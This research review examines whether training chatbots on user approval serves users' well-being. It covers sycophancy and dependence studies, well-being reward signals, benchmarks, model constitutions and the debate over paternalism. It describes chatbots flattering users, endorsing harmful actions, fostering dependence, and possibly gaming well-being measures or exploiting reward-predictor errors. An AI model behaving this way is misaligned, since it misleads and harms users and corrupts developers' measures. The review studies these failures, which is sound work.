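They started with 3,600 invented conversations, each ending with a request that a chatbot could answer in a disempowering way. They kept the 360 that most often drew such answers from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which were disempowering. Telling someone whether to leave their partner might count, while asking what they wanted from the relationship would not. The researchers then used best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of several candidate answers, and gradually increased the number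 of candidates.

In best-of-n sampling, choosing the standard reward model's top-scoring answer from more candidates barely changed the share of disempowering answers. Its scores therefore had a correlation of about zero with whether an answer was disempowering. By comparison, if half of all answers to a prompt were disempowering, a reward model that always scored those answers below the others would select one only when every candidate was disempowering. That would happen 6% of the time with four candidates and 0.4% of the time with eight.

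This is better than the thumbs ratings would suggest, and a developer who gave the raw ratings a large weight would probably do worse. But a neutral reward model gives no protection. If a chatbot already tends to decide things for its users, training with this reward model would leave that tendency in place, and a small extra reward for thumbs-up ratings could then increase it. OpenAI's main reward signal, by contrast, discouraged flattery before the update.

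The test's prompts were invented and chosen to be difficult, so they don't represent ordinary use. The judging model also sometimes classified very similar answers differently, and sometimes passed an answer because it added a phrase such as "but you know best" to the same advice.

Ratings collected later, once people know the consequences, would correct some of these errors better than others. Suppose 80% of users approve of a drafted message, and 80% of another group approve of a reply that confirms a false suspicion about a friend. A month later, half of those who approved of the message regret sending it, but only a tenth of those who approved of the reply have learned that the suspicion was false. If all of these users withdraw their approval, it falls to 40% for the message but only to 72% for the reply. A false belief can also keep people from finding evidence against it, since a user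 who has cut off a friend over an imagined betrayal won't hear the friend's side.

### Advice about disputes

Sharma and colleagues couldn't show that Claude's replies caused anything. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments, which can test whether an AI's replies have an effect. The experiments used situations like Nadia and Omar's.

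They first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta three sets of prompts: 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions such as lying to an employer. For each set, they calculated the share of replies that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

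The paper's headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did. This must mean 49 percentage points, although news reports such as The Decoder's repeated it as a percentage. On the general requests, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper's chart puts the models an average of 48 points higher. On the Reddit disputes, the models averaged 51% and the human rate was zero by construction, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 48.7, which rounds to 49.

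On the general requests, the models endorsed users' actions about 87% of the time, which is 48 percentage points above the human rate and more than twice as high. If they had endorsed users' actions 48% more often than humans did, their rate would have been about 58%.

Cheng and colleagues based that 87% only on replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the action, which for a typical model left 885 of the 3,027 general requests. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also calculated clear endorsements as a share of all replies. By that measure, two of the 11 models endorsed users less often than people did. When the researchers also counted implicit endorsements, all the models were more affirming than people.

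In the Reddit test, the models could answer only that the writer was or wasn't in the wrong, so a coin toss would have cleared the writer 50% of the time. The models' rate of 51% shows that they were bad at recognising these faults, but it doesn't by itself show a bias towards the user. When the researchers let the models answer freely, the rate was 56%. The comparison on general requests is better evidence of bias, because there the models and the human advisers answered the same questions.

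Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts about a dispute, read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong, and wrote a message to the other person. In the third, participants talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their past. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on a seven-point scale.

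| | Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

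In all three, people approved more of sycophantic replies than critical ones, but were less willing to make amends after reading them. In the messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone made no detectable difference to how people judged the dispute. Neither did being told that it came from an AI or from a person, although people trusted it more when told that a person had written it.

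The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view much less often, which may be one reason for the effect. Participants didn't seem to notice. In the live chats, they spontaneously described the chatbot as objective or unbiased about as often when it was sycophantic (7%) as when it was critical (8%).

The biggest weakness is that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a critical one, without a neutral baseline. They instructed the sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the critical one to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". After the live chats, people rated how right they had been at about 5.2 on average if they had used the sycophantic chatbot, and about 4.2 if they had used the critical one. If they would have given 5.2 without talking to any chatbot, the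 sycophantic one had no effect and the critical one made people doubt themselves. The researchers considered a neutral condition, but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

For the same reason, the ratings show that people prefer support to condemnation, but not that they would prefer flattery to an adviser who was kind about their feelings and honest about their part in the quarrel. Reply B, which asked what the user wanted from the friendship, was nothing like the critical chatbot.

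It is also unclear whether the people who became less willing to apologise were worse off. In the imagined disputes, a community had decided that the writer was at fault, so the writer probably did owe the other person something. For the live chats, the researchers chose ambiguous conflicts in which reasonable people could support either side. Some participants may have been like Omar, with good reason not to repair the relationship. Everyone answered the questions immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether those who intended to apologise did so, or what happened to their friendships.

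Experiments on politics point in a similar direction. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments that compared sycophantic chatbots with disagreeable ones. The last two had more than 1,000 participants each. The first also included a chatbot with no special instructions, a kind of comparison that the experiments on disputes lacked. An inflated opinion of oneself is again an immediate effect, and people may enjoy it.

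### A month with a friendly chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer. They studied relationship-seeking chatbots, which joke, express emotions, confide in users and talk as though they had lives of their own. A chatbot can be relationship-seeking without being sycophantic, but either quality can win approval without improving the advice.

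The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, ranging from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. They did this using a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity in larger or smaller amounts. In the main trial, 2,028 adults, chosen to be representative of the UK, each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal or political topics, and gave some a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

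The next table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial. Most measures use a scale from 0 to 100, but the health measures are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the chatbot, first session | +11 |
| How engaging people found it, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful people found it, average | +0.2 (not significant) |
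| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

People liked the friendlier chatbots more but were no better or worse off after a month. The estimate for emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, is fairly precise. Even if the true difference were 0.05 standard deviations, a random user of the better kind of chatbot would be doing better than a random user of the other kind only about 51% of the time. Friendly chatbots improved people's mood slightly more during a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month.

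First-day ratings overstated how much people would keep preferring the friendly versions. With each session, people found the friendly versions slightly less engaging and the formal ones slightly more so, which narrowed the gap by about 0.36 points. At that rate, the gap would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions, but the trial ended before then. A developer who collected ratings after a month would therefore still have favoured the friendly chatbots, but by a smaller margin.

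Measures of demand diverged from ratings. Over the month, users grew sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster among users of the friendly versions. A month with these versions also made people keener to seek out AI companionship in future, while a single conversation did not. A developer who judged chatbots by how much people wanted to come back could conclude that the friendly ones were getting better even though people were enjoying them less. This resembles the moreish content in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, except that here researchers measured wanting and liking separately.

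The researchers then classified people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. They found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, and called this a signal of dependency. That is close to the 25% expected if liking and wanting had each risen or fallen at random. The comparison between chatbots is more informative, because the researchers assigned people to chatbots at random. They estimated that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

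Approval and attachment both peaked with moderately relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot, and people reacted less well to the most relationship-seeking one. Kirk and colleagues compared their versions with 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was slightly less relationship-seeking than the versions at the peak. Training on approval might therefore make chatbots moderately relationship-seeking but no more than that. This is less worrying than endless escalation, but it is also the level at which attachment is strongest.

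The topic of conversation affected people's health slightly more than the chatbot's personality did. People who talked about personal matters liked the conversations better at first, but after a month their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower than that of people who talked about politics. This small difference may not mean that the personal conversations did harm, because people who had them were doing about as well as people who had only one conversation, while people who discussed politics were doing somewhat better. That comparison is only suggestive, since the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the one-conversation group or the four-week trial.

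Four weeks of short, scheduled conversations may also have been too little to help or harm most people. People who choose to spend hours a day with a chatbot because they are lonely could respond quite differently from a representative sample of adults.

Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on that trial, studied personal advice in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on topics such as health, careers and relationships. Following advice is a stronger sign of approval than clicking a button, since it takes effort and can go wrong, so it would be a natural signal for a developer to collect. Yet Sharma and colleagues describe the study as a randomised trial that found no discernible long-term benefit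 to well-being.

Advice can be good without improving a person's general well-being. Good advice about asking for a pay rise, for example, might help someone ask for one but leave their overall mood unchanged. A survey about life in general is an imprecise way to judge a single conversation, including a 20-minute one with a human careers adviser.

### Benefits and signs of good judgement

Some evidence suggests that users may be right to approve of chatbots. Kirk and colleagues note that earlier accounts credited AI companions with improving mood, reducing loneliness and easing suicidal thoughts. Their own trial doesn't rule out such benefits for people who are already lonely or distressed, because these people would make up only part of a representative sample.

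People can also benefit from a chatbot that contradicts them. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Sharma and colleagues found chatbots confirming false beliefs of this kind, so the same technology can push people in either direction. In the experiments on disputes, a critical reply left many people ready to apologise, even if they didn't enjoy reading it.

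*Tailored to you* describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People rarely adopted the badly justified advice. This suggests that people can judge reasons, at least when the faults are visible in the text. But when a reply omits the friend's point of view, the user can't see what is missing.

Over four weeks, people came to like the formal versions more, which is the closest thing to a preference for a less ingratiating chatbot. They rated the formal versions as just as helpful as the friendly ones throughout. A developer could therefore have removed most of the advantage of friendliness, without waiting, by asking people how helpful a chatbot was instead of how much they liked it. This would work less well for sycophancy, because participants in the disputes rated the sycophantic replies as better in quality and trusted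 them more.

### How the studies compare

| Study | Kind of evidence | How long it followed people | What people approved of | How they fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update | One company's account, no published figures | A few days | The sycophantic update, in a small test | Not measured |
| Sharma and colleagues, user ratings | Observational, over 500,000 conversations | One conversation | Conversations with potential for disempowerment | Some regretted what they did, while others kept false beliefs |
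| Sharma and colleagues, reward model | Test on 360 invented prompts | No users involved | Neither kind of reply, on balance | Not measured |
| Cheng and colleagues | Three randomised experiments, 2,405 people | One reply or conversation | Sycophantic replies | More sure they were right, less willing to make amends |
| Kirk and colleagues | Randomised trial, 2,028 people, plus 1,506 with one conversation | Four weeks | Friendlier chatbots, by a shrinking margin | No difference in emotional or social health |
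| Luettgau and colleagues | Randomised trial | One 20-minute conversation and a later follow-up | Many followed the advice | No discernible lasting benefit |

Only the randomised studies can show that a chatbot's behaviour caused a difference, and their results are less dramatic than those from the conversation records. The experiments on disputes found sizeable effects, but they measured people's intentions minutes after the conversation. The four-week trial measured well-being properly and found that the more popular chatbots made no difference to it. The worst outcomes, such as ended relationships and lost money, come from Claude's conversation records. They were rare, and nobody knows what the same people would have done without Claude, so these studies don't show that the replies people like cause outcomes this bad.

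The studies also show little about what training on people's approval would produce. None of the randomised studies trained a chatbot on the ratings it collected. The experiments described earlier did train on ratings, but the ratings came from simulated users. OpenAI's update is the only case in the table in which a developer added users' ratings to training and released the result, and the effect of those ratings can't be separated from the effects of the update's other changes.

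For training, the comparison that matters is between replies to the same request. The experiments on disputes come closest to this. People facing the same dilemma read different replies, and the better-liked replies made them less inclined to repair the relationship. The four-week trial compared whole personalities, and its averages could hide a link between approval and benefit among individuals. The people who liked their friendly chatbot most might have been the ones it helped, while it harmed others who liked it less, so that the two effects canceled out in the average. The experiment on quarrels proposed earlier could reveal such a link because it would include a rating and a follow-up for each randomly assigned reply.

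## Training signals based on needs and well-being

If the experiment on quarrels showed that approval was a poor guide to how users fared, the developer would still need another signal to train on. Someone would have to choose a concept of welfare, find a way to measure it, estimate how much each reply contributed to it, check those estimates against later outcomes, and decide how much weight to give them relative to what users ask for. Researchers have ideas about each step but have built little so far.

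*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has the most concrete plan, which is for companies to offer at least one optional, widely available mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Ordinary preference training would continue for tasks such as coding and summarising.

### From a concept of welfare to a reward

Anderson and colleagues count an interaction as good for someone if it supports their functioning and life outcomes over the longer term, and they avoid committing to one philosophical theory. Their examples of outcomes include less regret, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. These can conflict. After a quarrel, Omar might lose his friend, regret nothing, and never learn what lay behind the remark. He would then do well on regret but badly on relationships and beliefs, and the developer can't combine the three without some view of welfare.

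A training signal based on needs still requires this choice. The preferred definition of needs in *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence* (Watkins and Human, 2022) is gaps between what people want to accomplish and what they have achieved so far. A user who wants vindication and hasn't got it has such a gap, so the angry message could count as meeting a need. In their other 2022 paper, Human and Watkins describe a need as something necessary for a person's well-being or functioning, which would probably rule the message out.

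To measure well-being, Anderson and colleagues suggest asking volunteers follow-up questions days or weeks later. They would at first use the answers only to evaluate the chatbot, then use them to train it if they prove valid. For whole studies, they recommend established questionnaires such as the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks how far people agree with general statements about their lives.

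A single conversation about a quarrel would barely affect such scores. If reply B raised life satisfaction by 0.05 standard deviations on average, a researcher would need about 6,300 users per reply to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting the assumed difference in how many friendships survive would take only about 20 users per reply. Studies of specific outcomes need far fewer users, but they leave out more of a person's well-being, and a survey of surviving friendships would score the better outcome for Omar as the worse one.

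Even with a good measure, the developer has to work out which replies deserve the credit. Anderson and colleagues describe three signals, at increasing cost:

- Scores for features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's perspective, or offering sympathy without endorsing the user's account.
- A model that predicts the eventual outcome from the conversation so far, and so can give each reply some credit immediately.
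- Comparisons of whole conversations by how things turned out, for example by which user regretted less.

The second can work without changing which policy is best, through a method called potential-based shaping. Write $s_t$ for the conversation before reply $t$, $\Phi(s_t)$ for the predicted outcome at that point, and $r_t$ for the real reward, which is zero until the outcome is known. Training then uses

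$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

with $\Phi$ set to zero once the outcome is in. Let $\gamma = 1$, and score a friendship that survives as 1 and one that ends as 0. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.6 after a reply that asks about the friend, and 0.3 after a reply that drafts the angry message. The friendship then ends. The question earns 0.1, the draft earns −0.3, and the outcome brings a final −0.3. The total is −0.5, which is the outcome minus the starting prediction.

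The intermediate predictions cancel, so a policy can't raise its total reward by making a conversation merely look promising. A poor predictor slows training but doesn't change which policy is best. This protection depends on collecting the real outcomes. A developer who saved money by rewarding only the predicted outcome would again be training on a model's guesses, and the chatbot could learn to exploit the errors in those guesses. Anderson and colleagues note that the method also doesn't help developers choose which outcome to aim for.

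Some friendships would have ended whatever the chatbot wrote. Human and Watkins suggest that developers add analyses of necessity and sufficiency to machine learning, and they cite formulas by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On the figures assumed for Nadia and Omar, friendships end 70% of the time after A and 30% after B. If users received the replies at random, and no friendship that would survive A would end after B, the probability that A was necessary for a loss that followed it is

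$$\frac{0.7 - 0.3}{0.7} \approx 0.57$$

So a developer who blamed the draft for every friendship that ended after it would be wrong 43% of the time.

Developers can score features of a reply at scale, but someone has to check that the scores predict later outcomes. That check could mislead if chatbots ask about the friend's point of view mostly when the user already sounds ready to make up, because the friendship would probably have survived anyway. Randomly assigning replies would solve that problem, but a chatbot could still learn during training to add an empty sentence about the friend's feelings to every draft. The developer would therefore have to repeat the check on the trained model. Anderson and colleagues want companies to rerun their well-being tests after every major update.

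Finally, when a developer combines a well-being signal with approval, a fairly small change in their relative weights can change which reply most users receive. When 70% of users choose A, approval gives A a reward advantage of 0.85. Suppose a judge of well-being prefers B in 90% of comparisons, which gives B an advantage of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If the developer puts a weight $w$ on well-being and $1-w$ on approval, B has the higher combined reward once $w$ exceeds 0.28. With $\beta = 0.1$ and both replies equally likely before training, the optimal policy produces A 92% of the time at $w = 0.20$ and 10% of the time at $w = 0.35$.

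Anderson and colleagues propose setting the weights by a role the user picks. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. Omar could choose the concierge and get his message. But a furious user might well choose the concierge too, and the people who choose a well-being mode may not be those who would gain most from it.

### Recording why people choose

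Another proposal would change what developers collect from people. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference rankings mix people's values with their impulses, addictions and responses to social pressure. It proposes "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and record how values relate to each other. Such a model might accept only things people care about for their own sake, or accept a new value only if it corrects a mistake or omission in an old one. The restrictions apply to the form of values, so people can still disagree about which ones to hold.

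The main worked example is the moral graph, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* A chatbot interviews people about what they would pay attention to in choosing how an AI should answer a difficult prompt, such as a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion. Someone who starts with a religious rule might end up caring that the girl can talk to people with more experience of life. Participants then compare pairs of these values and judge which is wiser in that situation. Each judgement becomes a link in the graph, and the values that people judge wisest can guide the AI's answers.

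In the quarrel example, an interviewee might first want the chatbot to take the user's side, then decide that it should help the user explain what hurt. The graph would record the interviewee's reason, which a click does not. It would also record a general judgement about users in this situation, made by people who aren't angry at the time.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process with 500 Americans and three divisive prompts, and 89% thought the resulting graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. That is a good result for legitimacy, but it only measures approval of a procedure. It doesn't show whether anyone would get better advice, because the researchers left training a model on the graph for future work. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

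Needs-aware AI is at an even earlier stage. Human and Watkins call for definitions, measures and cooperation between disciplines, and write that they "do not propose answers". They do identify a difficulty for any working system, which is that it might infer from someone's behaviour that they were meeting a need when the person's own experience was different. For example, it could classify long nightly conversations about the quarrel as meeting the user's need for company when the user experienced them as brooding.

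### Scoring chatbots on support for needs

Researchers have begun to measure how well chatbots support people's needs. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) had four models advise seven simulated people, each of whom had just learned that a relative had dementia. GPT-4.1 played all seven, with different personalities and ways of coping. GPT-5.4 then rated how far the adviser in each conversation had supported or frustrated autonomy, competence and relatedness, the three needs in self-determination theory. Support and frustration have separate ratings from 1 to 7, and the table gives support first.

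| Adviser | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness | Average of support minus frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.29 / 1.05 | 5.14 / 1.00 | 5.10 / 1.00 | 4.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.90 / 1.29 | 5.86 / 1.10 | 5.05 / 1.00 | 4.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.90 / 1.10 | 4.38 / 1.14 | 4.52 / 1.00 | 3.52 |
| Mistral Medium | 3.76 / 2.10 | 3.67 / 2.86 | 3.86 / 1.14 | 1.73 |

The differences between models were statistically reliable on every measure except frustration of relatedness. All four models also wrote 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as the people they were advising and tended to offer solutions before exploring the situation.

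Better support for needs did not clearly go with better emotional results. GPT-5.4 also estimated each simulated person's stress and emotions at the start and end of the conversation. Claude came a close second on support for needs, but the simulated people it advised showed the smallest falls in stress and negative emotion. With only seven simulated people, Fonseca and colleagues couldn't detect any reliable difference between the advisers' emotional results. The study therefore doesn't show that better support for needs fails to improve emotions, but it also gives developers no evidence that raising the need scores would make people feel better.

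*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on something close to autonomy, people's capacity to shape their own future through their actions. GPT-4.1 wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six behaviours, and OpenAI's o3 scored the replies.

| Behaviour | What earned a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an odd preference, such as a love of palindromes, when it costs the user money | 42% |
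| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim without being asked | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user, who has asked the model to make it | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become, say, the user's partner or financial adviser | 33% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24% |

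Scores varied widely between companies. Anthropic's models averaged 60% on deferring important decisions, while xAI's averaged 18%. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, at 25%. Newer models weren't always better. On social boundaries, versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90%, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13%.

Developers could already train on scores like these, but Sturgeon and colleagues warn against it. They point out that experienced users may leave out details on purpose because they want the model's best immediate answer, so a model that always asked questions would annoy them for no benefit. The right behaviour also depends on who is asking. If Nadia and Omar each told a chatbot to decide whether to end the friendship, refusing might help Nadia think again but would only delay Omar, who has thought about it for years.

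Simulated users make these tests inexpensive and safe, but they have no needs, and a bad reply can't harm them. The imaginary caregiver, for example, has no relative with dementia. Fonseca and colleagues checked whether their simulated users stayed in character by having other models infer the assigned traits from the conversations alone, which the models did fairly well. But real people with those traits might react differently. The researchers also warn that some of the apparent relief may be mirroring, in which one language model copies the calmer wording of another. In HumanAgencyBench, each user sends only one message, so the test can't measure dependence that builds up over months.

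The use of AI judges is another limitation. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The o3 scores agreed with the average human score at 0.58, while individual people agreed with the average of the others at 0.32. So o3 is a reasonable substitute for a panel of crowd workers, but o3 and the workers only read the replies, without knowing how any reply had affected anyone. Fonseca and colleagues relied on a single judge for their need scores and didn't validate them with people. That judge came from the same company as one of the advisers, although it didn't rank that adviser first.

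### Principles in place of measurements

Companies have so far relied more on written principles than on measurements of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and states that it plays a crucial role in training. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) reports that the document is more than 35,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and that Askell had earlier confirmed that a leaked version was part of Claude's training.

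Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats users' long-term welfare as part of being helpful. TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude's 'Constitution,' and hints at chatbot consciousness* quotes it as telling Claude to consider users' "immediate desires" as well as their well-being, including "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests".

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* starts from users' autonomy, which it aims to maximise as far as is safe and feasible. It describes the assistant as fundamentally a tool for empowering users and developers. It treats minimising harm as a separate principle and lets users override some default behaviours. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it said its models should help users make their own best decisions, giving critical feedback when appropriate but not steering them towards an agenda.

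Either document would allow reply B, and probably also a draft with a warning. They seem to differ most when a user insists on the message and wants no comment. An assistant that aims to maximise autonomy has a strong reason to comply, but one that must also consider the user's long-term flourishing has a reason to mention the friendship at least once. OpenAI has given specific guidance on dependence for teenagers, which includes encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources, according to *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens*. Concern for long-term flourishing would support the same advice for a lonely adult.

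A written description of well-being can enter training through an AI judge that uses it to compare answers. This turns a concept of welfare into a reward without measuring anyone's welfare. The method is fast and can cover situations that no survey has studied. But if the judge is wrong about what helps people, for example after a quarrel, the process will not reveal the error.

Edelman and colleagues object that plain text also leaves too much open. Their example is a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A model told to be helpful could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. "Long-term flourishing" is just as open to interpretation in the quarrel example, which would weaken the training signal. If different readings of the principle led the judge to prefer B only 60% of the time, B's advantage would shrink from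 2.2 to 0.41. The judge's reward would then need 68% of the weight to outweigh users' approval of A, compared with 28% before. A longer document can narrow the possible readings, which may be one reason to write one of 35,000 tokens.

Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the ideals in its constitution (reproduced in Currier, 2026, *Claude's Constitution; Anthropic, January 21, 2026*). According to Lawfare, it is unclear what the constitution means for the average user, partly because its importance depends on how much it changes a model's behaviour. The HumanAgencyBench scores can't show how much it does, because Sturgeon and colleagues tested models released before Anthropic published the constitution.

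### Whether the problem of approval returns

A sceptic can object that none of these signals is independent of human approval. A well-being questionnaire is another form of self-report, and human approval partly shapes both the training of AI judges and the instructions they are given.

The objection is weakest for questionnaires about specific circumstances. When users rate a reply, they are judging the reply itself, so flattery can raise the rating directly. A question about whether they have someone to turn to in an emergency is about their lives, and a user who enjoyed the flattery but then lost their only friend would have to answer no. The question still fails for some people, such as a user who has grown content with friends who belittle them.

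Training a chatbot on users' answers to questions about their needs would also create new ways to fail. If the chatbot is rewarded when users say they have someone to turn to, it might learn to tell lonely users that they can always turn to it. More of them would then answer yes, even though they still lacked company. To guard against this, the developer could ask specifically about other people, or ask a friend of the user.

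AI judges don't necessarily share the faults of the human ratings they were trained on. Users tended to approve of conversations that put them at risk, but the reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested neither favored nor penalized disempowering replies. Asking a judge a precise question, such as whether advice about a friend mentions the friend's point of view, leaves it less room to reward flattery than asking which reply is better. Showing that mentioning the friend's point of view is good for users still requires evidence other than a judge's opinion.

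Using several imperfect measures helps if their errors differ. Suppose each of $k$ measures has a correlation of $\rho$ with benefit, and each pair of measures has a correlation of $c$. Put them on the same scale and take the average, and its correlation with benefit is

$$\frac{k\rho}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\,c}}$$

If four measures each have $\rho = 0.5$ and their errors are independent, $c$ is 0.25 and their average has a correlation of 0.76 with benefit. If they share most of their errors, so that $c$ is 0.8, the correlation is only 0.54, barely above the 0.5 of a single measure. Thumbs ratings, a question about mood right after the chat, and an AI judge trained on similar ratings could all overrate the same flattering reply. A record of whether the friends still meet would be wrong in other cases, such as Omar's.

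In HumanAgencyBench, four leading models used as judges agreed with one another at between 0.72 and 0.80. They may agree because they can all identify support for agency, or because similar training data gave them similar habits. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence from outside the judges.

An alternative to averaging the measures is to keep the goals separate and set limits on particular failures, such as unjustified agreement, as Anderson and colleagues suggest. A reply that scored +2 on approval, +1 on mood, +1 with the AI judge and −2 on later contact with the friend would average +0.5, so it would beat a reply that scored zero on everything. A rule that no measure may fall below −1 would reject it. The same rule would also reject a reply that helped Omar to leave, so the developer would need to know which negative scores meant that the user was worse off.

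The most convincing test would keep one good measure of well-being out of training. A developer could train one chatbot on approval and another on follow-up surveys and judges' scores, assign users to them at random, and compare the two on the held-out measure, such as accounts from users' friends. If the second chatbot did better, it would have helped its users rather than only learned to score well on the measures used to train it.

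Human and Watkins, Klingefjord and colleagues, and Anderson and colleagues all stopped short of training a chatbot. Anderson and colleagues write that existing work on alignment doesn't make long-term well-being a target of training. The nearest evidence comes from a randomised trial, cited by Fonseca and colleagues, of a chatbot that experts had fine-tuned for mental health. The trial reported significant reductions in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, which shows that a chatbot trained for therapy can benefit people. But the comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial can't show whether a chatbot trained on approval would have helped participants as much.

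## Paternalism and the fixed list of needs

A developer who trains a chatbot to serve people's needs has to decide what those needs are and how much each matters. Some users will disagree with those decisions, and the chatbot may then work against what they want to do what the developer thinks is good for them. Critics call this paternalism, which means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good without their consent.

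Petra, an invented climber, asks a chatbot for a training plan that will get her up a hard route in eight weeks. Such a plan would increase her training much faster than most coaches advise and could badly injure her fingers. Nobody else depends on her climbing, so the risk is almost entirely her own.

### Mill's objection

The classic objection to paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, never just for that person's own good. He did allow others to reason with the person, plead with them and even press unwanted advice on them, as long as the person makes the final decision.

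Mill thought that people care more about their own well-being than almost anyone else does, and know far more about their own circumstances. Anyone who overrules them has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or, even when true, may not fit the individual. A developer who chooses weights for millions of users relies on such presumptions. Most people who train as hard as Petra wants to may get hurt, but she may have already done it twice without injury.

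Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), points out that this reasoning can't support an absolute ban. If interference is wrong because it usually does more harm than good, it is permissible whenever it does more good, as seat-belt laws may. Dworkin also finds in Mill the argument that making one's own choices is part of being a person and has value even when one chooses badly, which would explain why Mill objected so strongly to interference.

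Even this argument permits some interference. Mill would not have enforced a contract in which people sold themselves into slavery, because they would lose the freedom to make any later choices. Dworkin takes this to mean that one may restrict people's freedom to preserve a wider range of freedom for them. A ruined hand would also limit Petra's later choices, but if that were enough to justify stopping her, it would justify stopping people from playing many sports.

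Mill also accepted that people aren't always the best judges of their own interests. Dworkin quotes him on things that improve people's character, "the want of which is least felt where the need is greatest". This is close to the view that people can need what they don't want. But Mill was discussing government intervention in general, and he still put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to intervene.

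### When interference may be justified

Dworkin's own answer relies on consent. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus orders his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, because he knows the Sirens' song will change his mind. Dworkin thinks that people who know they are prone to fear, temptation and ignorance would sensibly take out "social insurance policies" against some of their own decisions. These would cover decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, and decisions people make under extreme pressure. He doubts rational people would agree to an absolute ban on suicide, for example, but thinks they might agree to a waiting period.

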